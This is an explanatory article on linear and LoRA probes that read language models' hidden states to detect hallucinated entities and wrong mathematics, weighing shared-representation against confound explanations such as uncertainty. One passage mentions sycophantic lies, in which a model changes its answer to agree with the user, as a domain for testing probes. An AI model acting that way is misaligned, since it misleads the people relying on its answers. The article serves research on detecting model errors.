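# What an error detector has learned when it catches a kind of mistake it was not trained on

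## Background: detectors that read a model's hidden states

Language models are programs that continue a text, and some of what they write is wrong. An error detector flags the wrong parts. Some detectors look facts up or query a second model. Others read the language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. To build one of these, a researcher collects the numbers for many right and wrong answers and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Probes sometimes catch kinds of mistakes that were not in their training data. For instance, a probe trained on invented names and dates may also flag wrong answers in mathematics. Perhaps the model encodes a claim's lack of support in the same way wherever it occurs, and the probe detects that. Or perhaps the probe detects something else that tends to accompany both kinds of mistakes, such as uncertainty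 or an unfamiliar subject.

### From tokens to hidden states

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When tokens are drawn at random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

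Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts with one vector per token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of one layer in two steps, leaving out a rescaling:

h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁)

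hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token position separately and often retrieves stored facts. A token's hidden state at layer l is its vector hₗ. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so a hidden state carries many kinds of information, including the word itself, its grammatical role, the subject of the sentence and the likely continuations. Information about whether the sentence is right, if present, is only one part of this. A hidden state also depends only on the text up to its own token, so it can reflect which answer the model gives if it is taken at the end of the answer, but not if it is taken at the end of the question.

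### The linear probe

A linear probe reduces a hidden state h to one number, the estimated probability of an error:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight and adds up the results. It then adds b, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the total z into a number p between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a total of 2 gives p = 0.88. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

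The weights come from labelled examples. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked a model questions with known answers, let it answer freely, labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference, and discarded refusals. The probe then learns from pairs of hidden state and label, usually by logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until p is high for errors and low for correct answers, without changing the language model.

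A simpler way to choose w is to subtract the average hidden state of one class from the average of the other. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) give a reason to prefer this difference in means when the direction itself is of interest. If a second property overlaps with the one under study, logistic regression may tilt w away from the true direction to separate the classes more cleanly. This doesn't harm classification, but it matters when researchers push hidden states along w to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

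### Scoring a detector

The usual measure of a detector's performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC). It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose a probe gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

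An AUC well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank correct answers as more likely to be wrong than actual errors. This can happen when a detector is applied to new data, so Orgad and colleagues report the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC in their tests across datasets. This convention is generous because it gives a good score to a detector that would flag correct answers in practice.

How well a probe detects errors can depend a lot on which token it reads. With Mistral-7b-instruct, Orgad and colleagues got an AUC of 0.71 on trivia questions when the probe read the last token of the response, and 0.85 when it read the answer itself ("Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut). On mathematics, the same change raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.92. In both cases, the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

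### A little history

The first classifiers of this kind date from about 2015 and predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors, as Belinkov (2021) recounts in *Probing Classifiers*. Later studies, using models that are now well out of date, tried to predict whether statements were true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell ran true and false sentences on six topics through Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b. They trained a small neural network with three hidden layers on the hidden states from five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy reached 0.83 for Llama 2 and 0.71 for OPT. Also in 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. In the two larger Llama 2 models, the probes classified translations of Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

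Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reran the Azaria and Mitchell experiments in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got nearly the same figures. They also objected to the data because most of the false sentences came from random substitution, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34", and few models would write such sentences unprompted. On the original study's second test, which used 245 sentences written by OPT itself, the rerun gave an AUC of 0.77 but an accuracy of only 0.64. Raising the cut-off between "true" and "false" to about 0.89 lifted accuracy to 0.73, so part of the problem was that the scores had shifted upwards as a group, which lowers accuracy but does not change the AUC. Studies of transfer mostly report AUC, and a good AUC on new data does not mean that the old cut-off still works.

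### Two measures of uncertainty

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each token. If a model gives 0.7 to "Canberra", 0.2 to "Sydney" and 0.1 to "Melbourne" after "The capital of Australia is", the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and 1.10 if the three had equal shares.

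Token entropy can be high even when the answer is not in doubt, because a model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, address this by computing entropy over meanings. They sample several answers to the same question (ten in their main experiments), group answers that imply each other, and compute the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the samples. Suppose the samples are "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Sydney". The Canberra group has probability 3/5 and the Sydney group 2/5, so the semantic entropy is about 0.67 (using natural logarithms). Treating each wording as its own group would give 1.33.

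Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and task that Farquhar and colleagues tried, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact wordings. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, all the samples fall into one group and the entropy is zero, just as it would be for a correct answer given every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They target errors that change with the random seed, which they call confabulations, and set aside errors that a model has learned from bad data.

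How much this matters depends on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, semantic entropy scored an AUC of only 0.58, while probes on hidden states scored between 0.77 and 0.92. The entropy estimate was rough, based on five samples at a fairly low level of randomness. More samples might have narrowed the gap, but they probably would not have closed it, because models tend to repeat misconceptions confidently.

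One kind of uncertainty can also be high when the other is low. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a model may repeat one wrong answer, which makes semantic entropy zero, and still give the tokens of that answer a low probability. A probe that does not rely on semantic entropy may therefore still rely on another kind of uncertainty.

### Three meanings of "hallucination"

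Much of the literature calls these errors hallucinations, a confusing term. Orgad and colleagues cite a review that found 31 frameworks for it. In early work on summarization and translation, a hallucination was content that did not follow from the source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how the word later spread to fluent statements that are wrong about the world. The word now refers to at least three properties of a claim: being false, lacking support in what training has stored in the model's parameters, or contradicting a document the user has supplied.

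Suppose a museum opened in 1978, the training text gave that year many times, and a user pastes in a leaflet that misprints it as 1987. If the model answers 1978, the claim is true and agrees with the training text, but it contradicts the leaflet. If the model answers 1987, the claim agrees with the leaflet, but it is false and contradicts the training text. Suppose instead that the user provides no leaflet and asks about a village museum that never came up in training. If the model guesses 1978 and happens to be right, the claim is true but nothing supports it. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that separates hallucination from factual error, adds that some facts change with time, so an answer can match the training data and still be false by the time someone asks.

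"What the model knows" is ambiguous, because training stores associations as well as facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two false completions. A model that has learned nothing about a certain Brenda Johnston may write that she was born in Portland. The same model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because its training text repeatedly links Obama with Chicago. The Obama error rests on a strong association that gives the wrong answer to this question, while the Johnston error has no such association behind it.

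Most training labels record only the first property, because a researcher assigns them by comparing the answer with a reference and marking it "right" or "wrong". If a probe trained on such labels responds to lack of support, that is because being wrong and lacking support usually go together in the data.

### Confounds

A confound is a property that correlates with the label in the data and could produce the same result on its own. For example, in a set of 50 wrong and 50 right answers, the model might have been uncertain on 45 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones. A probe that detects only uncertainty would then classify 90 of the 100 correctly. It would do about as well on new answers from the same source, so the usual test on held-out data would not reveal the problem. Only the five confident errors and the five uncertain correct answers can show whether the probe responds to error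 or to uncertainty, and they have little effect on its average accuracy.

An error detector could be relying on the model's uncertainty, since hidden states carry information about it. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes to predict from a single hidden state whether semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, would be high or low, and the probes succeeded across several models and datasets. High accuracy at spotting errors shows that hidden states contain information that predicts the label, but not which information the detector uses.

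A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark built their datasets to expose this confound. For sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth and the probability that Llama-2-70B assigned to the text correlated at +0.85. For the same sentences with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, since "France" is still the most likely word after "The city of Paris is not in". They also trained a probe only on likely and unlikely text with no factual content. On a dataset of Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, this probe separated true from false statements well enough to look like a truth detector. On some of the datasets where truth and probability diverge, it did worse than chance. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent something about truth beyond the plausibility of the text, and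 their evidence supports this. They concede, however, that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

The control task, a standard safeguard, does not show whether a probe is reading a confound. In a control task, the experimenter gives the inputs random labels and retrains the probe. If the probe still does well, it is memorizing. Belinkov notes that linear probes tend to do better on this check than more complex ones. But a probe that reads a confound also passes, because the confound is present in the hidden states.

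Even a probe that reads exactly the intended property does not show whether the model uses that property, which Belinkov treats as a main limitation of the method. A hidden state can hold information that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

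## The case to explain: a detector of invented entities that catches wrong mathematics

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that learned from invented names and dates and then also flagged wrong mathematics. Mathematics was a side test, and the main aim was to catch invented details in long answers, such as medical or legal advice, while the model is still writing. Existing methods wait for a finished text, split it into claims and search for evidence on each one. Obeso and colleagues instead looked for wrong entities: names, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity occupies particular tokens, so a probe can score each token as it appears.

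### Where the labels came from

The training data had to contain long answers full of checkable details, some of them wrong. Some of the prompts came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts. Obeso and colleagues added LongFact++, which is about ten times as large. Most of its prompts ask about 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses replicate their DNA. The rest ask for biographies, research overviews with references, and the background of landmark American court cases. Each prompt ended with a request for as many specific details as possible, which gives a model many chances to invent some. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, open-weight models from 2024 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

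Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then checked the answers with web search. It copied each entity word for word, looked for evidence and labeled the entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be both real and correct in its context, so a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery would count as an error.

Obeso and colleagues counted claims labeled "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated. They instructed Claude to choose this label for very specific or obscure claims that it could not confirm. A true statement about a village museum would therefore get the same label as an invention if there was nothing about the museum on the web. The labels partly record how easy a claim is to verify, which depends on how well known its subject is.

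The researchers checked Claude's labels against those of a human annotator, who agreed on 84% of 50 entities. In a larger test, they reworded Wikipedia passages, planted 904 errors in them and had Claude label the results. Claude caught 729 of the errors, or 80.6%, and never picked out the other 175 for labelling. It also labelled 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated.

The second figure matters because most entities in an answer may well be right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 entities are wrong. At the rates in this test, Claude would flag 161 of the wrong ones and 126 of the right ones, so 44% of the entities it flagged would be correct. Obeso and colleagues add that Wikipedia material is probably easier to verify than what models usually make up. Labels from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, raised the measured AUC by only about 0.01 on 224 answers. This suggests the choice of annotator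 matters little, although two Claude models may well mislabel the same obscure claims.

Many of the labelled entities are numbers. A random sample of 50 includes "43.5 meters", "0.5 mg/L" and "15 patients", and dates are among the most common types. Some are closer to whole claims, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", where the academy is real and only the election or its date could be false. That the probe also catches wrong mathematics is therefore a little less surprising than it sounds, because its training data already included plenty of wrong numbers. Those numbers were always stated facts, though, not results the model had calculated.

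### The trivia questions in the training mix

The main training set pooled about 25,000 samples from five models. Roughly 3,000 were short answers to questions from TriviaQA, a trivia set with known answers. For these, the label came from comparing the model's answer with the known answer, and it applied only to the entity that answered the question.

To select these questions, Obeso and colleagues had the model answer each one five times with a good deal of randomness, and kept only those it got right all five times or wrong all five times. They then balanced the two groups. Filtering this way gives clean labels but removes the questions the model sometimes gets right. The model is usually certain when all five answers are right, but when all five are wrong it may be repeating a misconception or, often, making different guesses.

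Uncertainty alone therefore largely separates the two groups. The TriviaQA test questions went through the same selection, and on those for the smaller Llama model, plain token entropy reaches an AUC of 0.94. A probe trained on such examples could easily learn to detect uncertainty.

### Training on tokens and on spans

Claude labelled entities, but the probe scores tokens. Obeso and colleagues gave every token in a hallucinated entity the label 1, and all other tokens the label 0. This creates a difficulty. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the year is wrong, and a probe that has to give "born" a high score learns to flag harmless words. Their loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, therefore has two parts:

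L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ)

The first sum runs over all tokens i and the second over entity spans s. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln p when the label y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y is 0. The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are outside entities.

Suppose the probe gives the three words of "born in 2002" scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, and the span has the label 1. Before weighting, the token part adds 3.00, 2.30 and 0.11 to the loss, mostly because of the low scores on "born" and "in". The span part uses only the highest score and adds 0.11. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The probe first learns roughly where errors are, then learns to give a high score to at least one token in each wrong entity and to no token in a correct one.

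Training pushes down the scores of tokens outside entities early on, but these tokens stop counting when ω reaches 1 and the first sum disappears. A solution to a mathematics problem has no annotated entities, so the test on mathematics depends on how the probe behaves on text that its final objective excluded.

The probe reads the hidden state at about 95% of the model's depth, which is layer 30 of 32 in the smaller Llama model and layer 76 of 80 in the larger. By then the model has nearly finished computing its next-token probabilities, and information about its uncertainty should be easy to find.

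### Linear probes and LoRA probes

Obeso and colleagues trained two versions of the detector. One is an ordinary linear probe, which leaves the language model unchanged. The other adds LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way to retrain a model by adjusting relatively few numbers. LoRA keeps a large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold only 131,072. Training adjusts B and A in all layers below the probe, along with the probe's own weights.

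The LoRA probe usually detects errors better, but it is weaker evidence about the original model, because training can create a signal or strengthen a faint one. The default version also changed the model considerably. When GPT-4.1 judged their answers, the adapted 8B model beat the original only 34% of the time. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities raised its win rate to 53% and lowered the AUC on LongFact only from 0.894 to 0.890.

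Some adapted models also gave more cautious answers. In one example, the 70B model's answer named the wrong referee for a match, followed by a statement that it could not confirm this. Obeso and colleagues call such cases anecdotal and saw them only when the probe was on the last layer. The linear probe is more relevant to what the original model represents.

### Results

The detectors were tested on four datasets. LongFact and TriviaQA supplied new questions of the kinds used in training. HealthBench, a set of medical questions, was not used in training, but Claude labelled the answers in the same way as before, so it tested a new subject and not a new type of error. Only MATH, a set of competition problems, tested a new type of error. The model wrote one solution to each of 500 problems by greedy decoding, and a second language model judged whether the final answer was right.

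Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with three measures of uncertainty: perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it, so a token with probability 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. For perplexity and token entropy, as for the probes, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. To measure semantic entropy in long answers, they cut the text just before the entity and sampled ten continuations. For MATH, they sampled ten complete solutions and grouped the final answers.

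AUC on each test set:

| Test set | Model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
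| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 8B | 0.714 | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.780 | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

In long answers, the linear probe beats every measure of uncertainty, by margins from 0.09 on LongFact with the smaller model to 0.23 on HealthBench with the larger. So the probe uses some information that these simple measures do not capture well.

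The linear probe does almost as well on MATH as on LongFact, even though it never saw a labelled solution. But semantic entropy, which needs no training on labelled errors, scores 0.852 on the smaller model, against 0.845 for the probe. On the larger model, the probe leads by 0.864 to 0.793. Most of the shift in the gap comes from semantic entropy, which falls by 0.059, while the probe gains 0.019.

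With 500 problems, some of these differences could be chance. A standard approximation, due to Hanley and McNeil, gives the standard error of an AUC of A from m wrong and n right answers:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (mn)

An AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.017 if half of the 500 answers are wrong. If only 100 are wrong, which is quite possible for the larger model, the standard error rises to 0.025. The gap of 0.007 on the smaller model is therefore a tie. The gap of 0.071 on the larger model is about 2.7 times its standard error if half the answers are wrong, and 1.9 times if 100 are. These figures treat the two AUCs as independent, but both methods scored the same problems, which usually makes a comparison more precise. The probe's lead on the larger model is probably real, but it rests on one set of problems and one model.

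The linear probe's lead over semantic entropy on the larger model looks bigger at a strict cut-off. With the threshold set so that 10% of correct solutions raise a false alarm, the probe catches 69% of that model's wrong solutions and semantic entropy catches 40%. On the smaller model, both catch between 57% and 58%.

The tie does not show that the probe detects uncertainty, because two detectors can have the same AUC and flag different errors. It would be stronger evidence if the two also ranked individual problems similarly. The probe's lead could still come from detecting uncertainty, since ten samples give only a rough estimate of how uncertain a model is, and a probe with access to the hidden state might have a better one.

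### One token decides

A MATH solution has no marked entities, so Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token. If 399 tokens of a 400-token solution score below 0.1 and one scores 0.8, the solution scores 0.8.

This rule ignores where in the solution the high score falls. The label depends only on the final answer, so a high score on a correct intermediate number counts as a success if the final answer is wrong. An AUC of 0.86 shows that wrong solutions tend to contain higher peaks than right ones. Showing that the probe recognises mathematical mistakes would require marking the first wrong step in each solution and checking whether the peaks fall there. Long solutions also have more tokens that could produce a peak, which would raise any detector's AUC if wrong solutions tend to be longer.

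### Long answers teach more than short ones

Obeso and colleagues also trained some linear probes for the smaller model only on long answers and others only on trivia answers. The probes trained on long answers transferred better. On TriviaQA, they came within 0.05 AUC of the probes trained on trivia. On LongFact, the probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 AUC lower than those trained on long answers, and more trivia questions did not close the gap.

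They take the first result as a sign that long answers teach "broadly transferable cues for factuality". That may be right, but a probe that had learned only about uncertainty would also do well on TriviaQA, because the selected questions are easy enough that token entropy alone scores 0.94. The second result is harder to explain by uncertainty alone. The probe learns something from long answers that helps it identify wrong entities and that it does not learn from trivia questions. This could be a better sense of which claims lack support, or it could be the habits of Claude's labelling, which are present in LongFact's training and test data but not in TriviaQA.

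This experiment did not include MATH, so it could not show whether the success on mathematics depends on the trivia questions. If a probe trained only on long answers did just as well on MATH, the selection of trivia questions could not be the reason for that success. The three smaller groups of training data, from Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, contained no trivia, but Obeso and colleagues tested the probes for those models only on long answers.

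### What Obeso and colleagues concluded

In their abstract, they describe the MATH result as generalization beyond entities. They are more careful when discussing limitations, writing that the probes may have learned "a broader signal of model correctness" than the training aimed at, and that the extent of this "warrants further study". They also say their method does not target reasoning errors or contradictions of a source document.

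The caution is justified, because the paper compares the probe with measures of uncertainty but does not test whether it still separates right from wrong solutions that are equally uncertain or equally long. It also does not remove a candidate signal from the hidden states to see whether the transfer survives. Those tests were outside the paper's purpose. As long as the scores stay high, the reason for them hardly matters for a practical detector.

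### Has anyone repeated the MATH test?

Three later studies use the same material or cite the work, but none of them tests an entity detector on mathematics. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) trained probes on the same kind of entity labels with Qwen2.5-7B. Its linear probe scored an AUC of 0.90 on LongFact, 0.96 on HealthBench and 0.83 on TriviaQA. There was probably an error in the scoring or reporting of these results, because the AUC and accuracy columns are identical, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, and token entropy scores 0.31 on TriviaQA, far below random guessing.

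*Features as Rewards*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, provides better support for the entity result. Goodfire collected Gemma-3-12B's answers to LongFact++ prompts and had Gemini 2.5 label them using web search. It then used probe scores as rewards for further training. This training, together with a monitor that had the model correct itself as it wrote, cut hallucinations by 58% on 999 held-out prompts. So entity probes also work with another model and another annotator. Goodfire's account does not cover wrong mathematics.

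*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari et al., 2026) tried to rule out some confounds by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training a probe to predict whether the word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so an answer's length or style alone could not predict the label. Probes trained on TriviaQA scored between 0.68 and 0.74 on HaluEval and between 0.57 and 0.68 on PopQA, two sets of factual questions not used in training.

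This control does not fully rule out length or uncertainty as a confound, because the main probe is a small neural network, which can combine features. If wrong answers tend to be long, for example, the probe could learn that "False" goes with long answers and "True" with short ones. A linear probe cannot form such combinations by itself, so the linear results, which ranged from 0.60 to 0.70 on HaluEval, are more informative. The same labelling would work for MATH solutions.

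## Two explanations and what each predicts

Either a common representation of missing support or a confound could explain transfer. Both explanations can fit almost any result when stated loosely, but more precise versions predict different results for particular measurements.

### The explanations in symbols

A is the training domain (for example, invented entities) and B is the new domain (mathematics). The probe's score for a hidden state h is s = w·h. This omits the constant b and the sigmoid, which do not change the ranking of answers. z is some other property of an answer, such as the model's uncertainty.

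According to the shared-representation explanation, hidden states lie further along some direction v, on average, for unsupported claims than for supported ones. This is true of the same v in both A and B, even among claims with the same z. The probe transfers because its weights w overlap with v. A small set of directions (a subspace) could take the place of v.

According to the confound explanation, the score separates right from wrong answers in B only because it tracks z. Among answers with the same z, wrong and right ones have the same distribution of scores:

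P(s | wrong, z) = P(s | right, z)

To refute this explanation for a given z, a researcher must show that, among answers in B with similar z, the probe still ranks the wrong ones higher. If it does not, the probe was not detecting lack of support in B, whatever else the model may encode. Ruling out uncertainty still leaves familiarity, length and the difficulty of the question as possible explanations, so the shared-representation explanation can only gain support as alternatives are eliminated.

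The confound explanation also requires a common representation, but of z. The model has to encode z along roughly the same direction in both domains, or weights learned in A would not detect it in B. Transfer therefore shows that the model's representations of the two domains have something in common.

Transfer can rule out some confounds by itself. Marks and Tegmark consider a feature f⁺ that correlates with truth on two datasets, and a feature f⁻ that correlates with truth on one and with falsehood on the other. Their example of f⁻ is close association, which correlates with truth in sentences like "Paris is in France" and with falsehood when "not" is inserted. A probe that detected only association would fail badly on the negated sentences, so success on them would rule out association. Transfer from invented entities to mathematics does not rule out uncertainty in the same way, because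 uncertainty correlates with error in both.

The answer may also differ between layers and models. Marks and Tegmark found that in early layers of Llama-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction separating their negations. The two directions were perpendicular in somewhat later layers and aligned in layers after that.

### A probe can read several things at once

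Nothing forces a probe to read only one property. Its weights may be a sum:

w = g + d + c

Here g is a general direction for lack of support, d is a pattern specific to the training domain, and c is a confound. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes for truth often combine general and domain-specific directions in this way.

The following example of a mixture uses invented numbers. Suppose g, d and c are perpendicular and of length 1, and c encodes uncertainty. In the training domain, wrong answers average one unit further along each direction than right ones. Within each group, scores along the three directions are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is then Φ(gap / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the difference between the average scores of wrong and right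 answers, and σ is the standard deviation of scores within each group. A detector that adds the scores along all three directions has a gap of 3 and σ = √3, so its AUC is 0.89.

In mathematics, the pattern specific to entities no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and only adds noise, so the gap falls to 2 and the AUC to 0.79. Among answers with equal uncertainty, the gap is 1, σ is √2 and the AUC is 0.69. If the general direction did not distinguish right from wrong mathematics either, the AUC would be 0.66 overall and 0.50 at equal uncertainty. An AUC of 0.69 at equal uncertainty would therefore mean that only part of the transfer came from the confound. Real experiments will probably produce intermediate results like this more often than either extreme.

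Mixtures also make failed transfer harder to interpret. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The probes barely beat chance, with an AUC of about 0.55. Yet one probe trained on all their domains together did well on all of them, so a direction that worked across these domains did exist, and training on a single domain had not found it. As Ying and colleagues acknowledge, that direction may be a sum of several narrower ones, so the joint probe's success does not prove that the model has a single general representation.

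### Two detectors with the same AUC

A made-up set of 1,000 mathematics answers shows why an overall AUC cannot settle the matter.

| | Uncertain | Confident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Right | 150 | 450 | 600 |

Detector U measures only the model's uncertainty and flags every uncertain answer. It flags 300 of the 400 wrong answers (75%) and 150 of the 600 right ones (25%). Detector E flags 75% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones whether or not the model is uncertain.

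For a detector that only flags or does not flag, with ties counting as half, the AUC has a simple form:

AUC = (1 + share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged) / 2

Both detectors have an overall AUC of (1 + 0.75 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.75 and raise the same number of false alarms. But among the 550 confident answers, U flags nothing, so its AUC falls to 0.5. E flags 75 of the 100 wrong answers and about 112 of the 450 right ones, so its AUC stays at 0.75. A detector that behaved like U or E at random, with equal probability, would also have an AUC of 0.75 overall, but 0.625 among the confident answers.

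In practice, uncertainty varies even among answers classed as "confident", and a detector that picked up only these small differences could score above 0.5. A fair test therefore also has to check how well measures of uncertainty perform within the confident group.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran such a test on calculation questions about company filings. An answer counted as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. With Qwen3-8B, 19% of all answers were confident and wrong and 11% were uncertain and wrong, so almost two thirds of the errors were confident. With Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 5% and 35%, so one error in eight was confident. The same overall AUC can therefore reveal much more about confident errors in one model than in another. The share of errors that are confident may also be growing, because models increasingly decline to answer when unsure, as *What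 Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out.

Among the confident answers, Wang's linear probes scored between 0.70 and 0.77 across three models, while the best single measure from the model's output scored between 0.55 and 0.62. The probes evidently detect something besides those measures, but it may not be lack of support. A probe that read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, still scored between 0.70 and 0.73. That hidden state may already hold some of the coming answer, but it may equally reflect the question's difficulty, another possible confound. In a pilot test, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights scored 0.625 over all answers, so surface features of the text alone can raise a probe's score well above 0.5. Wang's probes were also trained and tested on the same kind of question, so although they show that a signal can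 survive among confident answers, they don't show that it transfers.

### Where the predictions differ

The confound column below names the property to which each test applies, since no single test bears on every confound.

| Test in the new domain | The probe reads lack of support | The probe reads a confound |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | They score higher than equally confident right answers, unless training backs the error | Uncertainty: they score the same as confident right answers |
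| Correct but uncertain answers | They score low if the model has grounds for them, high if they are lucky guesses | Uncertainty: they score high either way |
| Familiar subjects with false claims | They score higher than true claims about the same subjects | Familiarity: they score as low as true claims about the same subjects |
| Paraphrase | The score hardly changes | Wording, length or rare tokens: the score changes with the text |
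| Erasure of uncertainty | Transfer survives, perhaps weakened | Uncertainty: transfer falls to chance |
| Steering towards higher scores | The model doubts or withdraws unsupported claims in both domains, if it uses the representation | The confound changes, for example through flatter token probabilities or longer answers |

Confident errors can distinguish the two explanations only when the model's training doesn't support them. If a model has absorbed a popular misconception, its training supports the false claim, so a perfect detector of missing support should not flag it. A detector of uncertainty wouldn't flag it either, because the model is confident. If most of the confident errors in a test set are misconceptions, the AUC could therefore be near 0.5 under either explanation.

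False claims about familiar subjects raise a similar problem. Suppose a probe gives a low score to the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, an example from Cheang and colleagues. The probe may be measuring familiarity, or the model may encode something like support, but too crudely to distinguish "studied in" from "born in". The difference matters for understanding what the probe has learned, though it hardly matters for a practical detector.

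Paraphrasing does little to test whether a detector relies on semantic entropy, which should also stay much the same when the wording changes. It is most useful for ruling out confounds in the text itself. Erasure can remove too much. If uncertain answers are usually unsupported in the data used for erasure, deleting the direction that predicts uncertainty may also delete some of the information about support, so transfer that survives erasure is more informative than transfer that disappears.

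A null result from steering is compatible with both explanations, because a model can encode lack of support without using it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), for example, reports that probes detected hallucinations but steering had no effect.

### Is uncertainty part of being unsupported?

One could object that uncertainty is not a confound, because for a model, lacking support for a claim is the same as being uncertain about it. On this view, a probe that detects uncertainty detects what it should.

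Take a confidently held falsehood. A model multiplies 17 by 24 and answers 418 on every run. The correct product is 408. Semantic entropy is zero, yet neither the question nor the rules of arithmetic support the answer. A defender of the objection could say that the faulty procedure behind 418 is itself a kind of support. But then any answer a model gives reliably would count as supported, and the word would no longer distinguish good grounds from habit. (A misconception learned from training text is a weaker counterexample, since that text does back it.)

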